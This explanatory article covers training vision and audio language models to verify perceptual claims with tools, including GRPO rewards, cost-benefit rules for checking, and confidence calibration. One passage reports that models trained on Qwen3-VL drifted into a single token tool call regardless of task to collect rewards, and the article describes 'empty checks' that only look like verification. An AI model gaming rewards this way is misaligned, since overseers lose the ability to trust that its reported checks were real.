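# Training models to check perceptual claims with tools without being asked

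## What is an unprompted check of a perceptual claim?

A perceptual claim is a statement about what an image, a recording or another signal contains, such as an object's name, a count, the reading on a dial or the pitch of a note. Many AI models that accept images or sound can run code or image tools to test such claims before the user sees them. A check is a tool call or second look that a model makes to find out whether a perceptual claim is true. It is unprompted if it was neither requested by the user or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) nor triggered by a fixed program. Research on training models to make such checks dates mostly from 2025 and 2026 and covers vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and audio language models, which take sound as well as text.

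Suppose a user uploads five seconds of a single held note and asks which note it is. The model is inclined to say A4, the A above middle C, which is usually tuned to 440 Hz. It also has a code tool that could compute the frequency in well under a second. Nobody has told the model to run the code, so it has to choose between answering now and measuring first. If it measures and gets 392 Hz, the note is G4, not A4. A check that a model chooses because one of its possible results would refute the claim is called a falsification attempt.

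*PitchBench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave five audio language models synthesised notes and asked for the pitch in several notations. Google's Gemini 3 Flash favoured A4, although the recordings covered 61 different notes. Of its answers within the tested range, 74% were A4 when it used letter names and 78% when it used hertz. The larger Gemini 3.1 Pro named 14.9% of single notes correctly. Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus named 91.6% correctly, and a conventional pitch-detection program, of the kind a model could run as a tool, named 95.8%.

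The same measurement can happen in four ways. A developer can write a fixed program that runs a pitch detector on every upload and gives the model the result. The user can ask for a measurement. The system prompt can recommend one, for instance by telling the model to verify pitches with code. Or the model can have the tool but no instructions about when to use it, and decide for itself to take the measurement. Only the last of these is an unprompted check. The others are useful too, but a fixed program covers only the claims its author foresaw, and a user who asks for a measurement must already doubt the answer.

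Recommending a check and leaving the choice to the model can overlap. A model needs to know that a tool exists, so its input normally describes the tool, and a description like "use this to confirm pitch" already recommends a check. Training can also start from recommended tool use and produce a model that chooses freely. In *Reinforced Visual Perception with Tools*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4.1 to use image tools often, collected its solutions as training examples, and ended up with a smaller model that decides for each question whether to call a tool or answer directly.

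Checking is also hard to distinguish from plain looking, because the two look the same in a log of tool calls. A model that enlarges a distant sign before it has any idea what the sign says is gathering evidence for a first reading. It is checking if it has already read "Exit 14" and enlarges the sign to see whether that is right.

### How a signal becomes tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers. For pictures and sound, a separate network called an encoder produces lists of the same kind. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design with three parts: an encoder, a small network that merges each 2×2 block of the encoder's outputs into one token, and the language model. The encoder starts from patches of 16×16 pixels, so each image token covers 32×32 pixels.

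Models use different numbers of tokens for the same image. For an 896×896-pixel image, the formulas collected in *VTCBench* (2025) give 784 tokens for Qwen3-VL and 1,024 for Kimi-VL. Google's Gemma 3 divides the same image into 4,096 patches and averages them into 256 tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each of those tokens covers an area of 56×56 pixels.

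An image encoder can lose fine detail when it turns pixels into tokens. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) measured how much of a pattern a simple linear decoder could reconstruct from the tokens of a later Qwen encoder. The decoder recovered less than half of the variance once the pattern repeated more than 0.77 times per token, or about once every 42 pixels. In one photograph, a shoe has a logo of four white stripes. All four are present in the original pixels, but the logo spans only two tokens, or roughly two stripes per token, and the model counts three. With the picture enlarged four times, the logo spans eight tokens and the model counts four.

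Sound goes through a similar compression. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), the software resamples the audio to 16,000 samples a second, computes the energy in 128 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows, and passes the result to an encoder that outputs one token per 160 milliseconds, or 2,560 samples. A 25-millisecond window cannot separate two simultaneous tones less than about 40 Hz apart, and A4 is only 26 Hz below the next semitone, so much of the evidence for the exact note is in its overtones and in small differences of strength between neighbouring bands. Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus's 91.6% result shows that this evidence can survive the compression.

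More tokens are not always better. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) varied the number of audio tokens that reached the language model. With one encoder, cutting the rate from 12.5 tokens a second to 6.25 lowered the score on a general listening test by five points, and raising the rate to 25 lowered it by twenty.

Errors arise in at least two places, the vision encoder and the language model. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attribute them to the encoder. They tested fifteen models from 2025 and earlier on pictures that people can read but that are hard to put into words, such as text hidden in a detailed scene, and all scored at or near zero. Retraining only the vision encoder of one model raised its accuracy on the hidden-text pictures from 0 to 86.7%, while retraining only the language part left it at 0. The gain did not carry over to new tasks in other visual styles.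 The AllSpark Team found the opposite pattern in counting. They placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. Once there were more shapes than tokens, the language model's accuracy fell from above 93% to zero, even though the count still reached it and a linear classifier could read the right number from the encoder's output every time.

The wording of the answer doesn't reveal the error in either case, because "The note is A4" reads the same whether the model relied on the recording or on its training text. A language model continues a text with words that are likely given its input and its training, so when the input doesn't determine the pitch, the model tends to name a note that was frequent in the training text. Liessens Dujardin and colleagues suspect that this causes the excess of A4 answers. They also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the same recordings rose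 from 7.1% to 58.7% when they offered it five notes to choose from. Guessing accounts for part of that rise, but probably not all of it, so the model seems to have some pitch information that it doesn't use when it answers without options.

A tool can help because it goes back to the original signal. An enlarged crop passes through the encoder again with more tokens for each detail, and a computed frequency reaches the model as text, without passing through the encoder. Gao and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the decisive reasoning still happens in text, on the outputs of separate calls, and a better tool does not give the model sight. Their objection seems strongest for shapes that an encoder represents badly at any size, and weaker for numerical measurements. One of their own results is also evidence against it, since accuracy on the hidden-text pictures rose when they shrank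 the images, which takes one line of code.

### How training changes tool use

A model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and settings, such as the corners of a region to enlarge, in an agreed format. The surrounding software recognises the format, pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues. Whether a model checks therefore depends on which text it tends to write next, and training can change that tendency.

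In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to reproduce demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues used about 1,500 solutions from GPT-4.1, after discarding those that contained errors. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt, including its tool calls, is called a rollout. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, whereas a tool reward depends on whether or how the model used a tool. Zhou and colleagues used a nearly pure outcome reward, giving 1 for a correct answer in the required format and −1 for anything else.

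A popular algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a project on mathematical reasoning. Older methods train a second network to predict how well an attempt should go. GRPO compares attempts at the same question with each other instead. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

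For example, a model produces a group of four rollouts on a recording of G4, and each rollout gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Rollout | What the model does | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computes the frequency and gets 392 Hz | G4 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Guesses | G4 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Guesses | A4 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Runs code that prints only the length of the file | A4 | 0 | −1 |

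The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 if we divide by G rather than G − 1, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. A right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. GRPO assigns this advantage to every token in the rollout and makes tokens with positive advantages more likely, while limiting how far a single update can move the model.

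In this group, the rollout with the measurement gets the same reward as the lucky guess. An outcome reward can favour checking only on average, because over many groups, rollouts with a real measurement are right more often than guesses, and the tool-call tokens share in the credit. If all four rollouts are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. If the model never calls the tool, no rollout contains a measurement, so there is no checking to reinforce. Zhou and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations and saw tool use decline during training.

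### Missed, needless and empty checks

Rollout 3 in the table is a missed check, because a measurement would have corrected the answer and the model made none. A check is needless when the model's answer is already right and the check cannot improve it. If the recording had really held an A4, the same line of code would only have delayed the answer. Someone who knows the right answer can tell the needed checks from the needless ones afterwards, but the model cannot tell beforehand, so a model that catches many of its errors will normally make some needless checks too.

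Rollout 4 is an empty check because its tool call examines the wrong thing. A check is also empty if the code never runs or if the model ignores the result. Training can produce empty checks. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes early experiments that rewarded correct answers and sensible reasoning about tool results. According to the report, the models drifted into making a single tool call regardless of the task, which was enough to earn both rewards. Some of these calls were not empty, since an easy question may need only one. But the models would have scored very well on any measure that only counted the share of answers with a tool call.

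A check can also do harm. The fix rate is the share of initially wrong answers that a check corrects, and the break rate is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. The break rate is rarely zero, because tools make mistakes. When Liessens Dujardin and colleagues mixed rain, bells or crowd noise into the notes, the conventional pitch program's score fell to 36.7%, below the 42.9% of Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus. A model that always deferred to the program would have lost right answers on those notes.

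### From scripted programs to models that choose

The first systems to combine language models with image tools had little opportunity to check a doubtful result. In VisProg and ViperGPT, both presented at conferences in 2023, a language model turned the question into a short program, for example one that finds every cup in a picture, counts the cups and compares the number with the number of plates. Specialised vision models then carried out the steps. Zhou and colleagues credit VisProg with first showing that such tools improve a language model's results on a range of visual tasks. But the language model wrote the whole program before any of it ran on the image. The program could handle a doubtful result only if it already contained a branch for that case. Otherwise, the result went into the answer unchecked.

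In April 2025, OpenAI's *Thinking with images* presented o3 and o4-mini, two models that crop, enlarge and rotate a picture while reasoning and use what they see to choose the next step. OpenAI reported 95.7% on V*, a test of finding small details in large photographs, but acknowledged that the models made redundant tool calls and still misread images. It has since retired both. Open models followed within months, including DeepEyes, Mini-o3, OpenThinkIMG and Qwen3-VL. The Qwen developers first taught an older model to use image tools from about 10,000 simple examples, then had it generate some 120,000 longer interactions to train Qwen3-VL. OpenAI did not publish the rewards it used to train o3, but the teams behind the open models often published theirs, and other researchers can retrain those models with a different reward and see whether the checking changes.

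## When is a check worth its cost?

Whether a check pays depends on five quantities:

- q, the chance that the first answer is wrong
- f, the fix rate
- b, the break rate
- L, the loss from asserting an error
- c, the cost of the check

L and c need a common unit, such as dollars. If the model answers without checking, the expected loss is qL. If it checks and accepts the result, a wrong first answer stays wrong with probability 1 − f, and a right one becomes wrong with probability b. The expected loss, including the cost of the check, is then

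L[q(1 − f) + (1 − q)b] + c

Checking pays when this is less than qL, which simplifies to

L[qf − (1 − q)b] > c

The bracket is the change in the chance of a right answer. Solving for q gives the break-even point:

q > (c/L + b) / (f + b)

Suppose a check fixes 60% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, and running it is 1% as bad as a wrong answer. The break-even chance of error, q, is (0.01 + 0.05) / (0.6 + 0.05), or about 9%, so a model with a 95% chance of being right should skip this check. If the check never broke a right answer, the break-even q would be 0.01 / 0.6, or under 2%. If breaking 5% of right answers were its only downside, the break-even q would only fall to 7.7%.

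In this example, the check's tendency to mislead matters much more than the resources it uses, because most first answers are right and there are many more answers to break than to fix. At q = 5%, a hundred first answers include 5 wrong ones, of which the check fixes 3, and 95 right ones, of which it breaks almost 5. Higher stakes don't change this, because as L grows, c/L approaches zero and the break-even q approaches b / (f + b), which is again 7.7%. When q is below that level, a high-stakes claim needs a more reliable check or a more careful way of using the result.

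The rule is simple for a model that always adopts the tool's answer, because the bracketed term is then the tool's accuracy minus the model's. On the clean notes that Liessens Dujardin and colleagues tested, the pitch program scored 4.2 points higher than Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus, so a measurement is worthwhile if an error costs at least 24 times as much as the measurement. The program scored 81 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so for that model a measurement is worthwhile even if it costs up to 81% as much as an error. On the noisy notes, the program did worse than Qwen-3.5 Omni Plus, so using it would lower that model's accuracy on average, even if measuring cost nothing.

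Fix and break rates are averages over a set of questions, so they have to come from questions similar to the claim being checked. For example, cropping may fix many misread signs in sharp photographs but almost none in blurred ones.

### The value of information

The rule is a case of the value of information, a concept from decision analysis that Ronald Howard set out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives the usual definition for a risk-neutral decision-maker, which is the expected monetary benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing. For a check, that benefit is L times the bracketed term, which is also the most one should pay for the check.

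*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the concept to image tools. It defines the value of a tool call as the chance of a right final answer if the call runs, minus the chance if the software skips it. A single attempt either runs the call or skips it, so its log can't show the call's value, which has to be estimated from comparisons over many calls.

Information has no value if it can't change the decision. If a model would answer "Exit 14" whatever the enlarged sign showed, cropping and enlarging the sign is useless, even when the sign is hard to read. Decision theory therefore favors checks that try to falsify the model's answer.

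An ideal decision-maker can't expect to lose from free information, because it can always ignore it. When checks do more harm than good on average, the model must be giving the results too much weight. Liu and colleagues tested this with photographs of known objects. When they falsely told Qwen3-VL-30B that a detector had found no such object, the model's probability of calling the object visible fell to 0.14, compared with 0.99 after a truthful message. Instructing the model to distrust tool results that contradict the image raised the probability to only 0.46.

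In ordinary use, the same model's tool calls corrected wrong answers only slightly more often than they made right answers wrong, with a net gain of 1.9 percentage points per call. At that rate, an average call is worth making only if preventing one error is worth more than saving about 53 calls.

### Declining to identify

A model that is unsure can also hedge ("somewhere between G4 and A4") or decline ("I can't read the sign"). Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for a recognition system that may reject an input. In the cost-based version, which *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits to Chow, the system rejects an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If H is the cost of declining, a model without tools should decline when qL is greater than H. H is rarely zero, since the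 user wanted an answer, but a vague answer usually has a lower cost than a refusal.

Adding the check gives three options. The table uses the same check as before and assumes that declining causes a fifth as much loss as an error. All losses are fractions of L.

| Chance that the first answer is wrong | Assert it | Check and accept the result | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
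| 20% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Asserting a claim is best when its chance of being wrong is at most 9%, checking is best between 9% and 40%, and declining is best above 40%. This check is a poor choice for very doubtful claims because it leaves 40% of errors uncorrected.

But the model can also decline after seeing the result of the check. If the check confirms every error it fails to fix, then at q = 50% a confirmed answer is still wrong 30% of the time, while a replacement answer is wrong only 8% of the time. The model should therefore decline when the check confirms its first answer and assert the new answer when the check replaces it. The expected loss is 0.17L, which is lower than the loss from declining without checking.

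At q = 5% the advice reverses. If the check contradicts the first answer, the first answer still has a 61% chance of being right. The model should assert a confirmed answer and decline after a contradiction. Declining lowers the break-even q from 9% to about 4%, because a misleading result now gives the user a vague answer instead of a false one.

With these numbers, the model should never decline without checking. Doing so can be the best choice when a vague answer is nearly as useful as an exact one, as "a bird of prey" might be in a holiday photo caption. If declining is only a tenth as bad as an error, the model should decline without checking when q is between about 19% and 52%.

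All of these thresholds rely on an accurate estimate of q. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds might also suit a model that is overconfident about pitches and underconfident about printed text.

### What a check costs

A check mainly adds tokens for the model to write, running time for the tool, waiting time for the user, and context for the model to process afterwards. The extra context is easy to overlook. A language model normally processes its whole input again at every step, although software can reduce this repetition by storing earlier work.

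*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median step, defined as one call to the model plus any tools it started, cost $0.07. The model took a median of 4.9 seconds to generate its output, and the tools took 0.1 seconds to run. Re-reading earlier context accounted for 59.5% of all spending, and the model's output for 11.2%.

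A check in a short conversation should cost less than one in those sessions, where the median step re-read about 119,000 tokens. Suppose the model writes 200 tokens of code, re-reads 3,000 tokens and receives a 100-token result. At the prices Zhu and colleagues list for Anthropic's Opus models, that costs about $0.007. If the check also delays the answer by five seconds and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, the wait costs about $0.04, six times as much as the tokens. The total is around $0.05, so the ratio c/L = 0.01 in the worked example corresponds to an error that costs $5.

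**A short script** usually takes negligible time to run, and most of the delay comes from the model writing the code and reading the output. However, in the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the total tool time. A time limit on the script keeps c from growing without bound.

Cropping an image takes almost no time either. *Look Where It Matters* (Shabtay, Kimhi and colleagues, 2026) timed several models of the same size on one Nvidia H100 processor. Its own model, AwaRes, requests a crop in a short tool call without reasoning first. It averaged 0.61 seconds per question, including questions it answered without a crop, and the other models took 2 to 12 times as long. Giving DeepEyes a smaller starting image made it only 1.2 times faster, because it spent most of its time writing text. On a simpler task, rating the quality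 of photographs, *Zoom-IQA* (Liang, 2026) measured about 0.06 seconds with a zoom step, compared with 0.02 to 0.05 seconds for models without one.

Those are small models on dedicated hardware. For large commercial models, *How Should a Camera-First AI Agent Work?* (2026) estimates 1.2 to 9.3 seconds for a 64-token answer, excluding the time to upload and process the image. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot from camera images, its median response took 15.4 seconds, according to *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026). Each check adds at least one more such response.

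A crop can also save time if it replaces a full-resolution view of everything. *InSight-doc* (2026), which deals with long documents, approximates the time for P input tokens and R generated tokens as

T = αP² + βR(2P + R)

where α and β are constants for reading and writing. The P² term means that halving the input cuts the reading time to a quarter. By this estimate, shrinking each side of the pages to 35% and then zooming in twice takes at most about a third of the time needed to read them at full size.

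A **specialist model**, such as a separate detector or segmentation model, takes longer, and much of the delay depends on how the developer runs it. In *PixSearch* (2026), finding and cutting out the relevant object took 0.23 seconds when the main model did it itself and 1.60 seconds with a separate set of models. In *ISW-Agent* (2026), a system that finds underwater waves in satellite images, detection took a median of 20.1 seconds, which included loading the model into memory because the system restarted the detector for every image. A fast detector may not make the whole check fast. In *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026), another satellite system, most of the delay for the user arose outside the detector.

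The same tools can also cost very different amounts depending on which agent uses them. In *Solve Vision with Code*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial coding agents 500 visual tasks to solve by writing programs. The agents averaged between 3 and 25 tool calls per task and differed almost tenfold in cost, yet their scores were within 0.03 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. These costs are for whole tasks rather than single checks, but they suggest that a developer can't estimate c from the tool alone.

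### Choosing a check and knowing when to stop

When several checks are available for the same claim, as is often the case, the best one depends on q, the chance that the unchecked answer is wrong. Let L be the loss from a wrong answer. Suppose a crop fixes 30% of errors and costs 0.002L, a specialist model fixes 70% and costs 0.05L, and neither ever turns a right answer into a wrong one. At q = 10%, the crop has a net value of 0.028L and the specialist 0.020L. At q = 30%, the crop's net value is 0.088L and the specialist's is 0.16L. The specialist becomes the better choice once q exceeds 12%.

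In *Scores Are Not Decisions*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how many tools to give an agent before it starts a task. They prove that ranking tools by usefulness alone can select the wrong ones when their costs differ. A simple alternative is to keep adding tools until the value the next one adds, divided by its cost, is no longer above a fixed threshold. This can stop too early when some tools are useful only in combination. For example, turning a photograph upright fixes nothing on its own, but it may make a text reader useful. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues train their stopping rule to compare stopping now with stopping at the best later point.

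A model that checks a perceptual claim sees each result before it chooses the next check, which is an advantage it wouldn't have in this setting. The classic treatment of this kind of sequential choice is Martin Weitzman's Pandora's box problem (1979), in which someone pays to open boxes with unknown contents and must decide which to open next and when to stop. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a version in which exactly one box holds a prize. Each inspection shows for certain whether a box holds the prize, but multiplies the final reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

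Identifying a bird can have the same structure. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three species, and a right answer is worth 1. Guessing the most likely species immediately has an expected value of 0.60.

- If γ = 0.9, checks are cheap. The model should test the likeliest species and, if that fails, the next one. The expected reward is 0.86.
- If γ = 0.7, it should test the likeliest species once. If the test fails, the second species has a probability of 75%, and the model should name it without another test. The expected reward is 0.63.
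- If γ = 0.5, it should guess immediately, since even the best plan with a test is worth only 0.45.

Ding and colleagues report that even Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, can follow the optimal policy in their game when it has the probabilities. Getting the probabilities is harder. On factual questions, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.62, and a correction fitted to earlier answers reduced it to 0.03. These questions tested knowledge rather than perception, but the decision rule requires the same kind of estimate for q.

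A second check is also less useful when it shares a weakness with the first. Its fix rate applies only to the errors that remain after the first check, and a second crop of the same region may miss those for the same reason the first crop did. A different method, such as measuring the pixels, can then be more useful, even if its overall fix rate is lower.

### The cost of deciding

Deciding whether to check also takes computation. Researchers call such reasoning about one's own reasoning metareasoning. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) pointed out that metareasoning uses resources that could go toward solving the problem, so there is a best amount to spend on it. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated computations as actions with benefits and drawbacks. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of one of the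 book's chapters, lists a computation as not worth doing if the time it takes outweighs its benefit or if it can't make a difference.

The value of deciding when to check depends on how much q varies between questions. For the check from the start of this section, suppose that 80% of questions are easy, with q = 2%, and 20% are hard, with q = 40%. Checking every answer gains only 0.002L per question, because the harm on the easy questions almost cancels the benefit on the hard ones. Checking only the hard questions gains 0.04L per question. A perfect method for telling them apart would therefore be worth almost 0.038L per question, nearly four times the cost of a check. If every question had the same q, the method would be worth nothing.

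Having a model deliberate at length about each tool call uses more tokens and can lower accuracy. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-30B to report whether each tool was worthwhile, it made 5.9 calls per question instead of 2.7, used 26% more tokens, and fell from 70.8% to 60.0% accuracy. They also trained a small external classifier that reads the conversation so far and the proposed call, then decides in under 10 milliseconds whether to run it. After training on questions from the same benchmarks, the classifier cut token use by a third and raised accuracy to 72.5%. With a larger Qwen model, a classifier trained this way saved tokens but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

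A model's internal state may already indicate whether a tool call is needed. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a simple linear classifier that reads this state before the model writes anything. The classifier reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7% on tasks that did not focus on perception.

Such classifiers seem to estimate q better than f and b. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the need for a tool, which exists when the model's unaided answer would be inadequate, from the tool's utility, which is the improvement it brings. Small networks that read a model's internal state predicted need fairly well but utility poorly, because utility also depends on what the tool will return and how the model will use it.

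Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often the tool misleads, as well as on how likely the model is to need help. In one test, web search improved 44% of the answers that needed help and worsened 32% of those that were already good. If we treat these shares as the chances that a search fixes an inadequate answer or spoils a good one, searching helps on average only when the chance of an inadequate answer is above 42%, even if we ignore the time and compute it takes. A model that knew this chance exactly but assumed that searches never mislead would search far too often.

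### Who bears the loss

The developer or a customer pays for the tokens, and the user waits. The loss from an error may fall on someone else, such as a patient whose scan the model has misread. In the worked example, a developer who counts only a tenth of that loss raises c/L from 0.01 to 0.1, which raises the break-even q from 9% to 23%. The model then skips checks on claims whose chance of error is between those two figures, although checking them would be worthwhile if the full loss were counted. A training reward that penalizes tool calls implicitly sets a value for c/L.

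L also varies between questions that look alike. Someone who photographs a mushroom may want a caption for the picture or may be about to eat the mushroom. The image is the same in both cases, so the model has to infer the stakes from the conversation.

A benchmark that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else removes these differences. Every wrong answer scores zero, and so does declining, so H equals L in the notation above and even a wild guess is never worse than declining. If the benchmark instead subtracts k points for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, an error scores 1 + k points less than a right answer and declining scores 1 point less, so H/L is 1 / (1 + k). A penalty of four points gives the ratio of 0.2 in the table. Right-or-wrong scoring also leaves out c, unless the benchmark reports time or tokens separately.

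Some fields already treat abstention as a legitimate result. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* calls the option to abstain essential in medical diagnosis and safety-critical systems. *OpenGlass* (2026), a project on camera glasses that describe the wearer's surroundings, counts safe abstention as a success when the image doesn't contain enough evidence. In 120 test cases, the systems it compared abstained 22% to 38% of the time. The system that abstained least was a version of MiniCPM-o 4.5 that reasons before it answers. It also had the lowest success rate, 85.0%, compared with 90.8% for the same model without the reasoning step.

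## Can a model find its perceptual errors without tools, by confidence or by looking again?

The rule for when to check depends on q, the chance that the first answer is wrong, so the model has to estimate q before it calls a tool. It may not need the tool if it can correct itself by looking at the image again as it reasons. In both cases, the model needs a way to detect its own perceptual errors.

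A useful confidence signal is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The signal should also be calibrated, meaning that it matches the model's accuracy. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to check.

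### How well confidence predicts errors

Four signals are common:

- stated confidence, a number that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is
- agreement, the share of repeated answers that match the most common one, when software asks the same question several times or in several wordings
- token probability, which comes from the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens
- an internal probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal state

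For a multiple-choice question whose K options have scores z₁ to z_K, the token probability of option k is

exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

For longer answers, software can average the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote.

A model can't read its own token probabilities or a probe's output unless software passes them to it. If the software instead starts a check whenever one of these signals drops below a threshold, the check isn't unprompted, because a fixed program triggers it. Training could still use these signals to teach a model which claims to doubt.

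A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors unless the model has been trained for this. In *VL-Calibration*, Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) asked two sizes of Qwen3-VL for confidence scores on thirteen benchmarks, most of them visual mathematics or other visual reasoning. The average AUROC was 0.52 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for the 8-billion-parameter one. On DynaMath, one of the mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model got 49% of the answers right but reported an average confidence of 0.93. If it relied on that figure, it would set q at 7% and skip a check that is worth making from 9% upward, even though about half its answers were wrong. When Xiao and colleagues removed the pictures, the model still reported a confidence of 0.70.

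Training can improve this considerably. Xiao and colleagues used GRPO with a reward for right answers and a penalty of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is smallest when c = p, so the model does best by reporting its real chance. After training, the average AUROC was 0.76 for both sizes, and the calibration error of the smaller model fell from 0.42 to 0.10. Its confidence on the questions without pictures fell to 0.22.

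The trained model reports its confidence in what it saw separately from its confidence in its reasoning. Xiao and colleagues had no labels for how certain the model's perception was, so they estimated it to train the first kind of confidence. They counted perception as certain if hiding 80% of the image changed the model's token probabilities a lot and if the model, given the full image, concentrated its probability on a few possible next tokens. On 1,500 image descriptions, this measure had an AUROC of 0.75 for detecting the ones Gemini 3 Pro judged faulty. It requires a second pass with most of the image hidden, but no tool that examines the image.

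Even the trained confidence may reflect the question more than the particular attempt. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, studied models with the same training. Hiding a model's own reasoning from it before asking for its confidence raised average confidence by 0.01 to 0.02, whereas in the untrained models it had lowered it by 0.04 to 0.08. Inserting a single error into an otherwise sound description, argument or answer lowered confidence by less than 0.1 on average, and errors in the image description had the least effect.

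Expressions of doubt also had little effect on confidence. In the untrained 4-billion-parameter model, 78.5% of remarks like "wait" or "let me recheck" changed the confidence by no more than 0.02. After training, the confidence moved more often, but it didn't systematically go down. A model with this kind of confidence might still make good decisions about which questions to check, because q is higher for harder questions. It would have more trouble judging whether a second look had resolved the doubt.

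In a small experiment, token probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024, on 100 food photographs with four possible answers each, and then degraded the photographs in various ways. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. With strong glare, where the model made 13 errors, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 and token probability 0.91. Many other conditions had only a few errors, so their high AUROCs are weak evidence.

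In the darkest photographs, accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below chance, while the average token probability fell by only 0.06. The AUROC of token probability on these photographs was 0.62, and the data didn't rule out 0.5. Ferdous recommends testing image quality before the model sees the picture. That seems sensible, since a short program can measure brightness and token probability apparently doesn't reveal when the model is guessing.

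Stated confidence and token probability often disagree. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use this disagreement as evidence. They fit a simple formula to questions with known answers, using as inputs both signals, the similarity between them, and two measures of how concentrated the option probabilities are. A rise in any input can only raise the formula's confidence estimate. They report better calibration and error prediction across open and commercial models. The fitted formula applies to multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't cover a claim such as "the sign says Exit 14", which has no list of options.

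Neither agreement nor token probability reliably catches an error that the model makes consistently. A model that answers A4 to most recordings will give the same answer when asked five times, and it may well assign A4 a high probability each time. A probe could sometimes do better. In the AllSpark Team's counting experiment, comparing the linear classifier's number with the written answer would have exposed each error. But that classifier only counts shapes, and other claims would need their own probes.

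### Confidence in single claims

A description of a photograph can contain a dozen perceptual claims, and a single score for all of them doesn't show which to check. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, propose a method called TACO that scores the claims separately. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into yes-or-no questions about one fact each, such as "Is there a truck?"
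2. It rewords each question in n ways.
3. The vision-language model answers every version, and the software computes a confidence for each claim.
4. The language model, which never sees the image, rewrites the original answer to fit the results.

The simpler version of the confidence score is the fraction of the n answers that match the majority. The other version adds up the probabilities of those answers and divides by n. If four of five answers are "yes", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the first score is 0.80 and the second is 0.68. The second usually did better on yes-or-no questions about objects.

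On AMBER, a benchmark of image descriptions, TACO reduced the share of descriptions with invented content from 49.5% to about 29% for the older LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 34.8% to 28.4% for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The descriptions lost little real content. Qwen's covered 63.3% of the objects in the picture without TACO and 61.9% with it. But TACO can make right answers wrong. CogVLM2 answered 88.5% of one set of object questions correctly without TACO and at most 87.4% with it.

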